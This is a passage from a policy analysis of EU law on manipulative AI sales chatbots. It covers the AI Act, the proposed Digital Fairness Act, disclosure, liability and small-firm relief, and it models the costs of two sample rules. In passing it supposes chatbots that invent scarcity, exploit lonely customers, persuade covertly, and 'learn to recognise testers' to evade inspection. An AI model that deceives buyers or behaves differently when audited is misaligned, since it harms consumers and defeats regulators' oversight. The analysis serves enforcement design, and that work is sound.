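3. this caused them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
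4. the result was, or was reasonably likely to be, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot falsely says that only two pairs are left, and a runner pays €80 for shoes worth €50 to her. Her €30 loss is probably not significant harm. If the chatbot does the same to 100,000 people, together they lose €3 million, but the shop's lawyers will argue that many small losses don't add up to a significant one. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines help the authority somewhat because they recognise financial harm and treat scale and cumulative effects as relevant, but they don't bind courts.

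The AI Act's preamble says that a breach does not require intent to cause harm. But the word "purposefully" in Article 5 could make the ban hard to apply if a chatbot learned from sales records that false claims of scarcity work, without anyone telling it to lie. The preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. Article 5 therefore costs honest sellers little, but it leaves most everyday manipulation to consumer law. Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

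Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would set a much lower threshold. It would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way, even without proof of significant harm. It would bind every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar rule in the DSA binds only platforms and excludes practices that consumer law or GDPR already covers. "Interface" describes buttons and countdown clocks better than sentences a chatbot writes. The proposal's general bans on misleading and aggressive practices should cover those sentences, but a drafter could avoid disputes over this by explicitly naming automated conversation.

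The proposal combines this general ban with a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. The list has 62 items, including ten manipulative designs known as dark patterns (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the banned tactics would include false claims that a product is almost sold out. Small shops can follow a blacklist without a lawyer, and the authority doesn't have to prove that a practice affected anyone's decision.

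A blacklist can also catch harmless conduct or fall behind new techniques. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), published by CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the proposed ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to switch on extra login security. Parliament could fix that with an exception for security messages. To keep up with new techniques, the Commission could add items to the list without a new law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) supports this power and argues that it should cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

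### Whether authorities can prove manipulation

Conduct rules are attractive because they leave honest sellers' techniques alone and stop sales that buyers would reject. But these benefits depend on enforcement, which has been poor. A 2022 Commission study found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps used by EU consumers (cited in BEUC, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*). Not every dark pattern is illegal or does much harm. However, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says that existing law often prohibited these designs, and that they spread because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

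Chatbots may be easier to investigate than human salespeople, because an authority can pose as a customer thousands of times at little cost. If a chatbot makes a false claim about stock levels in 2 per cent of conversations, an inspector who runs 149 test conversations has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.95). The inspector can compare the claim with the shop's stock records.

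The method works less well for manipulation aimed at a few people. If the chatbot exploits only the one customer in a thousand who sounds lonely, the authority needs about 3,000 ordinary test conversations, or testers who convincingly play lonely customers. A chatbot might also learn to recognise testers. Requiring businesses to keep their instructions to the chatbot and a sample of real conversations would help, but would add a compliance cost and create a store of private messages that needs protecting.

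Mistakes by the authority also harm honest sellers. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 shops use manipulative chatbots. A test that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 45 manipulative shops and about 48 honest ones. A person therefore has to review each flagged case before the authority acts, or honest shops will switch off useful chatbots for fear of a mistake.

Some manipulation involves no false statement. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, describing rival books flatly was among the most effective techniques, and each flat description may have been accurate. Such manipulation has to be proved from the pattern across descriptions, for example by comparing how warmly the chatbot describes sponsored and unsponsored products of similar quality. The experiment also suggests a way to test the effect on buyers. An authority could require a shop to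 tell a random sample of customers how the chatbot had influenced them, offer them a free return, and report how much more often they accepted than a comparison group did.

Limits on data are easier to verify than limits on conduct, but they would do little to stop manipulation because persuasive AI needs so little data. A better rule would restrict conduct through a short list of testable bans, such as false scarcity, invented discounts and hidden sponsorship, and a general clause for serious cases that the list misses.

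### Protection for particular groups

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, but it must show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that sells ruinous loans to people in debt. It is less likely to cover one that sells overpriced shoes to lonely people, because the harm is small and loneliness may not count as a social situation.

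Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act applies the same idea to prices. If a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, it could not use profiling to set personalized prices in a way reasonably likely to cause harm. Under both Articles 12 and 13, traders would not have to process extra data to find this out.

The test of reasonable certainty spares a small shop the expense of checking customers' ages, and spares customers the checks. But it also gives an advantage to shops that never ask about age, because they can treat a 15-year-old as an adult while a competitor that asks has to apply the ban. A drafter could reduce this advantage by holding shops responsible for whatever their own software infers. If the software has already classified a customer as a teenager to choose shoes for her, the shop shouldn't be able to say it didn't know.

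Article 12 of the proposal also contains no general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although the Commission's impact assessment preferred an option that included one, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Article 5(3) does let an authority judge a practice from the viewpoint of vulnerable consumers. It defines vulnerability by disability, age, credulity or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

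Commentators disagree about whether this definition is too broad or too narrow. Sibony and colleagues welcome it because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough, arguing that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to pressure. CCIA Europe argues that expecting traders to "reasonably foresee" vulnerability may require platforms to monitor users' behaviour and process sensitive data.

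CCIA's objection is serious for the general definition but weak for Articles 12 and 13, which expressly rule out such a duty. A rule can avoid most of the difficulty by restricting a technique instead of protecting a category of people. For example, it could forbid a chatbot to press for a sale because a customer shows signs of distress. The shop would not need to find out in advance who is vulnerable, because the duty would begin when the customer showed distress.

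A rule that protects one group concentrates costs on the firms that serve it, and some may stop doing so, as many makers of children's videos did after YouTube stopped behavioural tracking on those videos. If a debt charity closed its chatbot for fear of liability, people in debt would lose a valuable source of help.

### Disclosure

New York State requires disclosure where the Digital Fairness Act would impose a partial ban. Since November 2025, businesses that use an algorithm to set a customer's price from personal data have generally had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice costs little to add and still allows useful discounts. But customers can't tell from it whether they are paying more or less than others, so only those with time to compare offers can use it.

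Labels had no clear effect on people's choices in the book experiment, so there is little reason to expect much from them. A disclosure rule therefore gives consumers little of the protection that a stricter rule would, though it spares sellers most of the cost.

Disclosure can do more if the consumer must also confirm the purchase before it goes through. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act concerns automated systems that can conclude contracts for a consumer, such as shopping agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that the consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases, or none. If a seller pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, or the provider has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever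 the consumer chose.

This clause would shift business from agents that earn commissions to agents that charge a subscription, because only subscription agents could buy things without stopping to ask. People who can't afford a subscription would face more interruptions, much as users of the free version lose out in Casner and Leisten's model. But the interruptions also protect them, since users of free agents are the ones exposed to paid recommendations.

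Article 26 seems to leave a gap for assistants that recommend products but can't buy them. A chatbot that persuades someone to buy sponsored shoes and then sends them to the shop's checkout has not concluded a contract, so Article 26's duty to stop and ask would not apply. General rules on hidden advertising may still apply. Article 26 also excludes financial services, although manipulating someone into taking out a loan can do far more harm than manipulating them into buying shoes.

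### Whom to bind

A rule should usually bind whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which depends on where the manipulation comes from. If the shoe shop instructs a general-purpose model to generate claims that stock is running out, the shop, as the deployer, controls the harm. If the shop buys a ready-made sales agent whose supplier trained it to pressure hesitant buyers, the shop may not know about the manipulation. Article 5 of the AI Act covers both cases because it prohibits placing a manipulative system on the market as well as using one.

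Binding the supplier can save much duplicated testing. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same sales agent. If each spends €3,000 testing it, they spend €30 million in total. If the supplier tests it thoroughly for €1 million and recovers the cost through its fees, each shop pays €100. Small shops gain most relative to their size, because testing is a fixed cost.

But suppliers can't foresee every instruction that shops will give. If the law holds them responsible for all of these instructions, they may block honest sales talk to be safe, or refuse small customers who are unprofitable to supervise. Their duty to police shops could also let them favour their own assistants, the same conflict of interest that Apple had.

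If the law binds only the shop, the outcome depends on bargaining power. A large supplier writes the contract and a small shop accepts it, so the shop may carry liability for a model it can't inspect. In theory, the shop could demand a guarantee from the supplier and pay a little more for it.

Article 11 of the Digital Fairness Act is a possible model for dividing the duty. It binds influencers, who are paid to promote products to their followers, and requires the brands that hire them to ensure, by contract or other means, that they comply. A rule on AI could similarly make the supplier responsible for how it trained and tested the agent, and the shop responsible for the instructions and product information it gives the agent. Each would have to give the other the information needed to comply.

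The law may need to name the suppliers of shopping agents expressly. A US federal appeals court recently held, on the record before it, that the user who directs Perplexity's shopping agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems under a computer misuse law. If courts reason this way in consumer cases, a supplier could argue that the customer made the purchase. Article 26 places its duties on the trader that offers the agent, which avoids that argument.

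### When a platform leaves the market

A platform can also respond to a duty by ending the service. The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, requires each paid political advertisement to carry a label and a notice showing who paid for it, how much, and whether it used targeting. The regulation allows online targeting only with explicit consent given separately for political advertising, and it forbids profiling with sensitive data. Its definition of political advertising covers some messages about legislation as well as elections.

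Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both cited legal uncertainty, and Google also said that advertisements on such a wide range of issues would be hard to identify reliably. Both stopped around the time the rules took effect, so parties and campaigners lost two of their largest advertising channels even though the regulation did not ban the advertisements.

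The regulation's maximum fine, 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, helps explain the decision. For a platform with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €6 billion, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it has an expected cost of €6 million. Political advertising earns large platforms only a small part of their revenue, and a modest risk can outweigh the profit from it in a small country. Websites with few EU visitors may have reasoned similarly when they cut vendors after GDPR.

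The companies had reasons to present the law as unworkable, since leaving also puts pressure on lawmakers, but the result matters more to a small campaign than their motives. The likely losers are new parties, local candidates and charities with few followers, who used paid advertisements to reach strangers, as a new shoe shop does. Established parties can still use television, mailing lists and unpaid posts to their existing followers. Researchers could test this by using Meta's public archive of past political advertisements to compare parties that had relied heavily on Meta's advertising with parties that hadn't, before and after October 2025.

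Suppliers of persuasive AI are most likely to withdraw from uses that earn them little and carry a large, uncertain penalty. They won't readily give up shop chatbots, because businesses pay well for them. They might more easily forbid customers from using their AI for political campaigns, debt advice or services for elderly people. A drafter can reduce this risk by defining the covered conduct narrowly, letting suppliers ask the authority for a ruling in advance, and basing the fine on revenue from the service. Such a fine may deter too little if the service is a small part of a large company, so repeated or deliberate breaches could still carry the higher maximum.

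### Relief for small firms

According to Dolejš, the Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders of every size that target EU consumers, and authorities would consider size only when setting penalties. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, stresses in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* that the law is not just for large technology companies.

SMEunited, which represents crafts and small firms, argues in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that Europe lacks enforcement rather than rules, that a craftsperson with a web shop can't navigate several overlapping laws, and that new duties should fall on the platforms and business models where the risks lie. Its point about overlapping laws fits the evidence on fixed compliance costs. Its claim that small firms are not the source of manipulative practices is harder to assess, because the finding that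 97 per cent of sites had dark patterns covers only the most popular sites.

Three retail associations add, in a statement published by EUbusiness, that compliant retailers would pay the costs while sellers outside the EU ignore the rules. This is a fair objection to adding duties without enforcement. The Commission's answer is a parallel proposal that would let it investigate large cross-border cases itself, fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, and require non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU. Those powers will help against large foreign marketplaces, but less against thousands of small sellers that can close and reopen under another name.

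It makes more sense to exempt small firms from record-keeping than from the ban itself, since telling the truth about what is in stock costs an honest shop nothing, and a false claim harms a buyer just as much when it comes from a small shop. A full exemption would save small firms the most money. The DSA, for example, exempts most platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover from its ban on manipulative interfaces. But with a full exemption, a large company could route risky selling through small partners, and a shop near the threshold would have a reason not to grow.

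Standard tools could cut fixed costs without weakening the protection. An authority might approve a set of chatbot instructions and presume that any shop using them unchanged has complied. Suppliers would compete to offer approved chatbots, though a costly approval process would favour the largest suppliers. A shop with unusual products might also find the standard instructions too restrictive.

Lower penalties are another form of relief. Under the AI Act, small firms face the lower of the two maximum fines instead of the higher. A shop with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000 for a breach of Article 5, not €35 million.

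A delayed start gives firms time to prepare but doesn't remove the cost of complying, and it leaves consumers unprotected in the meantime. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that requires many businesses to redesign their websites. GDPR allowed two years, and most firms in one survey still weren't ready. The bans on deception need little preparation, so they could start first, and duties to redesign interfaces or keep records could follow.

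A staggered start could also produce evidence that GDPR did not. If a record-keeping duty starts applying to comparable groups of firms six months apart, researchers can use the later group for comparison. Starting with large firms would be less useful, because large and small firms differ in many other ways.

The Commission estimates that the whole package could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million consumers. Part of that saving is a transfer from sellers. A regulator should separate this transfer from the savings in lost time and unwanted goods before comparing the figure with what firms spend on compliance.

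### Ban, default setting or consent prompt

A ban suits practices that nearly everyone would refuse on reflection, such as false claims about what is in stock. It requires no effort from users, and sellers can't trick them into consenting. If people differ on whether they want a practice, a ban takes it away from those who do, so a default setting or a prompt may be better.

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would mainly require companies to let users turn off addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions that encourage excessive use. The Commission rejected requiring these features to be off by default, partly because that could disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Users would therefore have to protect themselves by finding the setting and changing it. If the features were off by default, companies would have to persuade users to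 turn them on and would lose revenue from those who didn't bother.

Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people blamed the law instead of the companies. She notes that 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. That figure leaves out people who opposed action and doesn't represent the public. ATT is better evidence that defaults matter, since most users refused tracking when the phone blocked it until they agreed. But people enjoy autoplay more than tracking, so they might turn it back on more often than they agreed to tracking.

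Article 29 of the proposal would ban designs that undermine the new rules, which should stop companies from hiding the off switch but wouldn't help people who never look for one. A default of "off" for heavy users or late at night might protect those most at risk while leaving others alone, though companies would have to monitor use.

Consent prompts work best when the question is short, rare and easy to understand. A customer can sensibly decide once whether a shopping agent may spend up to €50 without asking. If the agent asks her to approve a conflict of interest at every purchase, she may soon approve them all without reading. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) favours a browser or phone setting that automatically signals to every site that the user rejects tracking, and would treat attempts to override it through banners as unfair. A similar setting could instruct every shop's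 chatbot not to use personal details to press for a sale. This would spare small shops the cost of designing their own prompts, but browser and phone makers would control the wording and the default, so the law would have to set both.

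## Working through the costs of two sample rules

Lawmakers often negotiate rules without knowing how much the rules will cost. According to the Council of the EU (2026), 64.2 per cent of the EU proposals under negotiation had no estimate of the cost to businesses, and 12.8 per cent had a full one. Even a rough calculation helps, as long as readers can see which numbers come from evidence and which are guesses.

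Rule A would bar AI sales assistants from using personal data, much as ATT restricted advertisers. Rule B would bar them from deceiving buyers or exploiting vulnerabilities they know about, as the AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act do in part. It would also require the model provider to test for both deception and exploitation.

### What Rule A costs a seller

A seller's yearly loss is roughly

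revenue × share of sales using the restricted technique × fall in effectiveness × (1 − share recovered by other means) + compliance cost.

The fall in effectiveness is the proportion of those sales the seller would lose if it changed nothing else. The share recovered is the proportion of the lost sales it wins back, for example by moving its budget to search advertising.

| Rule A | Small seller | Large seller | Basis |
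|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 million | $100 million | Assumed |
| Share of sales using personal data | 30% | 5% | Assumed |
| Fall in effectiveness | 37% | 37% | Assumed, borrowed from ATT |
| Share recovered | 20% | 60% | Assumed |
| Compliance cost, first year | $20,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Loss | $108,800 (10.9%) | $940,000 (0.9%) | Calculated |

The small seller loses 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.80 = $88,800 in sales and spends another $20,000 on compliance. If it relied on personal data as little as the large seller and recovered as much, it would still lose 2.7 per cent of revenue, because compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue.

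The 37 per cent is the relative fall in click rates on Meta that Aridor and colleagues measured. Their estimate of lost revenue already reflects how much each shop relied on Meta and how much it recovered, so it would be the wrong input, but it is a useful check on the result. The small seller loses 8.9 per cent of its sales, near the bottom of the 8 to 40 per cent range they report for exposed shops relative to others.

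The 30 per cent share of revenue from Meta and the 37 per cent fall are probably both too high for a typical small seller. Only one shop in 20 in the 2024 draft got more than 18 per cent of its recorded revenue from Meta, and 30 per cent is high even allowing for sales that Google Analytics credits elsewhere. In the political experiments, personal information added only 0.4 points to an average persuasive effect of 9.4, or about 4 per cent. With a 4 per cent fall instead of 37, the small seller loses $29,600, two thirds of which is compliance costs.

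Figures from California give the compliance cost some support. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, has written rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the initial cost for a small business at between $6,058 and $38,225, followed by $16,377 a year. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the work on automated decisions includes mapping the firm's data, writing notices for customers and handling their opt-out requests. Rule A would require no audits, so it might cost less. The $200,000 for the large seller is a guess.

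Official estimates often count only compliance costs. CMC (2024), in comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the CPPA's earlier first-year estimate of $3.5 billion covered only wages and contractors and left out how consumers and businesses would respond. The objection is sound, although the chamber represents businesses that would pay. In the small seller's case, compliance is less than a fifth of the total cost.

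### What Rule B costs a seller

| Rule B | Small seller | Large seller | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 million | $100 million | Assumed |
| Share of sales using a banned technique | 10% | 15% | Assumed |
| Fall in effectiveness | 34% | 34% | Assumed, borrowed from the book experiment |
| Share recovered | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| Compliance cost, first year | $5,000 | $50,000 | Assumed, includes the provider's higher fees |
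| Loss | $22,000 (2.2%) | $2.6 million (2.6%) | Calculated |

The large seller has the higher share of affected sales because it has more data for refining its techniques. The 34 per cent figure comes from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 40.7 per cent of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot hid its persuasion, and 26.8 per cent when it described the books neutrally (13.9 ÷ 40.7 = 0.34). The openly persuasive chatbot would give a larger fall (56 per cent), but much of its persuasion was enthusiastic praise, which Rule B would allow. Outright invention was rare, and only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others.

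How much a seller recovers depends on what it stocks. Persuasion in the experiment moved people between books, so a shop with a wide range would keep many of these customers, while a single-brand shop would lose them. If the small seller recovered nothing, its loss would rise to $39,000, or 3.9 per cent of revenue, which is still well below its loss under Rule A.

### From lost revenue to profit

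The formula adds lost sales to compliance costs, but a dollar of compliance costs reduces the seller's profit by a full dollar, while a dollar of lost sales reduces it by less. Suppose both sellers have the same margins as the shoe shop, which sells a pair for $80, pays $60 to supply it and spends $15 on advertising to sell it. When a visitor leaves without buying, the shop saves the $60 but has already spent the $15. It loses $20 of profit on an $80 sale, or 25 cents for each dollar of lost sales.

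| Fall in profit (calculated from assumed margins) | Small seller | Large seller |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | $42,200 (68%) | $385,000 (6%) |
| Rule B | $9,250 (15%) | $687,500 (11%) |

The small seller does better under Rule B and the large seller under Rule A. Large sellers might therefore argue for strict privacy rules instead of limits on manipulation, because the privacy rules would cost them less and weaken their small competitors.

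### Adding buyers' gains and losses

Now assume a market of 100 such small sellers and one large one, with a million customers between them. Some of the sales they lose go to other sellers, and some are purchases that buyers would have regretted. As in the earlier example, the shoes would have been worth $90 to a buyer who wanted them and goes without, and $50 to a buyer who would have regretted the purchase.

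| Each $100 of lost sales | Rule A (assumed) | Rule B (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer gets an equally good product elsewhere | $40 | $40 |
| Buyer goes without something she wanted | $50 | $20 |
| Buyer avoids a purchase she would have regretted | $10 | $40 |

The evidence for the $40 of regretted sales under Rule B is slight. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points after a persuasive chatbot and by 3.2 points after a neutral one. The difference of 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, is about 5 per cent of the books people had first kept. Hidden persuasion had changed the choices of about 14 people in 100. If all the extra regret was theirs, a little over a third of them regretted the choice.

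Rule A also gives customers some privacy and protection from fraud. The calculation includes $1 per customer a year for these benefits, about what ATT may have saved each American in reported fraud.

| Yearly effect on the market | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on sales that no seller makes | −$1.44 million | −$0.64 million |
| Compliance costs | −$2.20 million | −$0.55 million |
| Buyers' gains and losses on purchases | −$0.24 million | +$0.53 million |
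| Privacy and avoided fraud (assumed) | +$1.00 million | $0 |
| Combined effect | −$2.88 million | −$0.66 million |

Rule B does better than Rule A, but on these assumptions both rules cost more than they deliver. Rule B would need another 66 cents of benefit per customer to break even. The benefit could be that large for purchases that harm people more than an overpriced pair of shoes does. If the regretted goods were worth $20 to their buyers instead of $50, Rule B would roughly break even. The table leaves out the cost of enforcement, which is likely to be higher for Rule B because deception is harder to prove than the use of data.

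### Which assumptions decide the result

Changing the inputs shows which of them the ranking depends on. All the alternative values are assumed.

| Change | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.9m | −$0.7m | B |
| Effectiveness falls by 4% under Rule A, not 37% | −$1.4m | −$0.7m | B |
| Rule A costs as little to obey as Rule B | −$1.2m | −$0.7m | B |
| Effectiveness falls by 4% and Rule A costs as little to obey as Rule B | +$0.3m | −$0.7m | A |
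| Buyers wanted all the goods that they go without under Rule B | −$2.9m | −$1.5m | B |
| Each seller tests its own assistant under Rule B ($30,000 small, $300,000 large) | −$2.9m | −$3.4m | A |
| Customers value the privacy at $5 a year | +$1.1m | −$0.7m | A |

The 37 per cent figure, which attracts most attention in debates about ATT, does not change the ranking by itself, but the cost of testing under Rule B can. Rule B loses its lead once compliance costs each small seller about $25,000, which is within California's range for a small business's initial costs, and costs the large seller ten times as much. The case for Rule B therefore depends heavily on the provider testing once for everyone.

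The ranking also reverses if the value of privacy reaches about $3.20 per customer a year. CNIL cites an estimate that British consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year, or about £16 per person. This estimate covers far more than the sales assistants in one market, so only a small part of it belongs in this calculation. For an online pharmacy, whose customers tell the assistant about their illnesses, a value of $5 per customer a year may be reasonable.

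Rule A also wins if it is cheap to obey and personal data matter little to persuasion. It could well be cheap if the provider cuts the assistant off from customer records, which would spare each shop most of the paperwork. But the gain would then come almost entirely from privacy, and the assistant could still lie about how many pairs are left.

Comparing the costs of two rules is fair only if both estimates use the same data and methods. In its statement, the CPPA estimates that its chosen rules would cost $4.8 billion over ten years, and that a less strict alternative, with fewer audits, would cost $7.8 billion. A weaker version of the same rules should not cost more. The agency may have updated the estimate for its chosen rules but not the one for the alternative.

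The CPPA's form also has boxes for the costs that individuals will bear and the number of businesses that will close. The agency entered "Unknown" in both, although its longer assessment, CPPA (2024), has a section on costs that businesses pass on to others. Entering "Unknown" is more honest than entering zero, but it leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know about who bears the costs.

### Recording exposure before the rule starts

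A regulator can replace many of these assumptions with measurements by preparing before the rule takes effect. A year or more ahead, it could ask a sample of sellers how much they rely on AI assistants and what data the assistants use. It should ask as early as possible, because firms may change their behaviour once they expect a rule, as some did before GDPR.

The survey answers should use the same industry codes as official statistics. Deisenroth and colleagues had to match Meta's industry labels to the government's by hand before they could compare exposure with prices. They also inferred exposure from data on which users refused tracking after ATT began. A survey that used the official codes and was taken in advance would avoid both problems, and researchers outside the company could use it.

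### Phasing the rule in

A phased start works best if the early and late groups are alike. A regulator could pair similar sectors, such as shoes with clothing and furniture with kitchenware, and draw lots to decide which sector in each pair starts a year earlier.

Phasing in a rule by region is harder for online sales, because one shop serves buyers in many regions. The rule could instead follow the buyer's location, so it would cover an assistant's conversations with some customers before others. Sellers might find it simpler to change the assistant for everyone. Buyers in the later regions would then get the protection sooner, but comparing regions would understate the rule's effect.

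Phasing in a rule can also exaggerate its effect. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (2026) points out that most research on privacy measures covers rules that protect only some users, such as iPhone owners, and so misses how the industry adapts when a rule covers everyone. After ATT, advertisers who disliked the less precise iPhone advertisements could buy Android ones. They would have had less reason to switch if neither platform had allowed tracking. A regulator should therefore keep measuring the effect after the rule has been extended to the last group.

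The privacy think tank FPF (2025) notes that California's new privacy rules took effect on 1 January 2026. The deadline for a business's first cybersecurity audit depends on its annual revenue. Businesses with more than $100 million have until April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million until April 2029, and those with less until April 2030.

This schedule mainly gives smaller firms more time, so the groups of firms with different deadlines aren't similar. Comparing firms just above and just below $100 million in revenue would help, because a business with $101 million is much like one with $99 million, except that it must finish its audit a year earlier. But few firms are that close to the line, some may hold down their revenue to stay below it, and the result may not apply to a shop with $1 million in sales.

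The comparison groups also have to be large enough. Suppose shops' yearly sales growth typically varies by 30 percentage points around the average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the small sellers' 8.9 per cent loss of sales under Rule A, a study needs about 180 shops in each group. For the 1.7 per cent loss under Rule B, it needs about 4,900. A survey might be enough to study Rule A, but studying Rule B would probably require tax records.

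### Publishing results and setting a review date

In the sample market, Rule A reduces total sales by 4.8 per cent, but small sellers lose 8.9 per cent and the large one loses 0.7 per cent. The total doesn't show this difference, so a regulator should publish results by firm size and count firms that have closed. It should also publish results by consumer income. Shops rarely know what their customers earn, but researchers can group complaints, prices and refunds by the average income of the buyer's postal area, much as the research on fraud after ATT compared areas.

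CNIL says that a sound evaluation needs a rule that has reached its full effect, a credible comparison and independent evaluators. Waiting for the full effect could leave small firms with a badly designed rule for years, but a review after one year would mostly measure one-off compliance costs. A regulator could publish a short report on warning signs after one year and hold the full review after three. The law should set the review date and the measures in advance, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.

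The EU's evaluation of its consumer law shows that a review can lead to a new rule, though slowly. According to the Commission's proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, the evaluation covered three directives over the years 2017 to 2023 and found that they were still needed but had gaps online. The proposal is meant to fill those gaps. It came about two years after the evaluation, which appeared in October 2024, and is not yet law, so some of the gaps will have lasted a decade or more before they are filled.

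One of the proposal's aims is to reduce harm to consumers from problematic digital practices. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* puts the cost of unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year at least, or about €18 for each person in the EU. A later review could repeat that estimate with the same method, but would also need a comparison group to show whether the rule caused any change.

### Signs that a rule is failing

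Small firms may leave the market, but closures are a late sign of trouble. ATT drove many advertisers off Meta, yet the number of businesses hardly fell. A regulator will see trouble sooner by counting the small sellers that switch off their AI assistants. If small sellers switch theirs off while large sellers keep using them, the likely cause is compliance cost or fear of liability, and approved standard settings may help. If the sellers that close had depended on deception, the rule may be working as intended.

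Complaints may not fall, which is hard to interpret on its own because people learn where to complain from publicity about a new rule, and buyers rarely notice hidden persuasion. Only 14.6 per cent of the people who used the secretly persuasive chatbot in the book experiment reported any bias. The regulator should compare complaints with those in sectors where the rule has not started, and run the same test conversations every few months. If complaints rise while assistants deceive fewer testers, people are probably reporting a larger share of the harm. If the tests show no improvement either, sellers are ignoring the rule or have found techniques that it doesn't cover.

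Spending may also move to one platform. A regulator can ask model providers and advertising platforms each quarter how much they earn from sellers of each size, and check whether one company's revenue is growing while its rivals' revenue shrinks. Under Rule B, it should look most closely at providers that sell sponsored recommendations in their own assistants. If shops spend less on their own chatbots and more on those recommendations, the manipulation may have moved to the provider's assistant, and the regulator should run the same tests on it.
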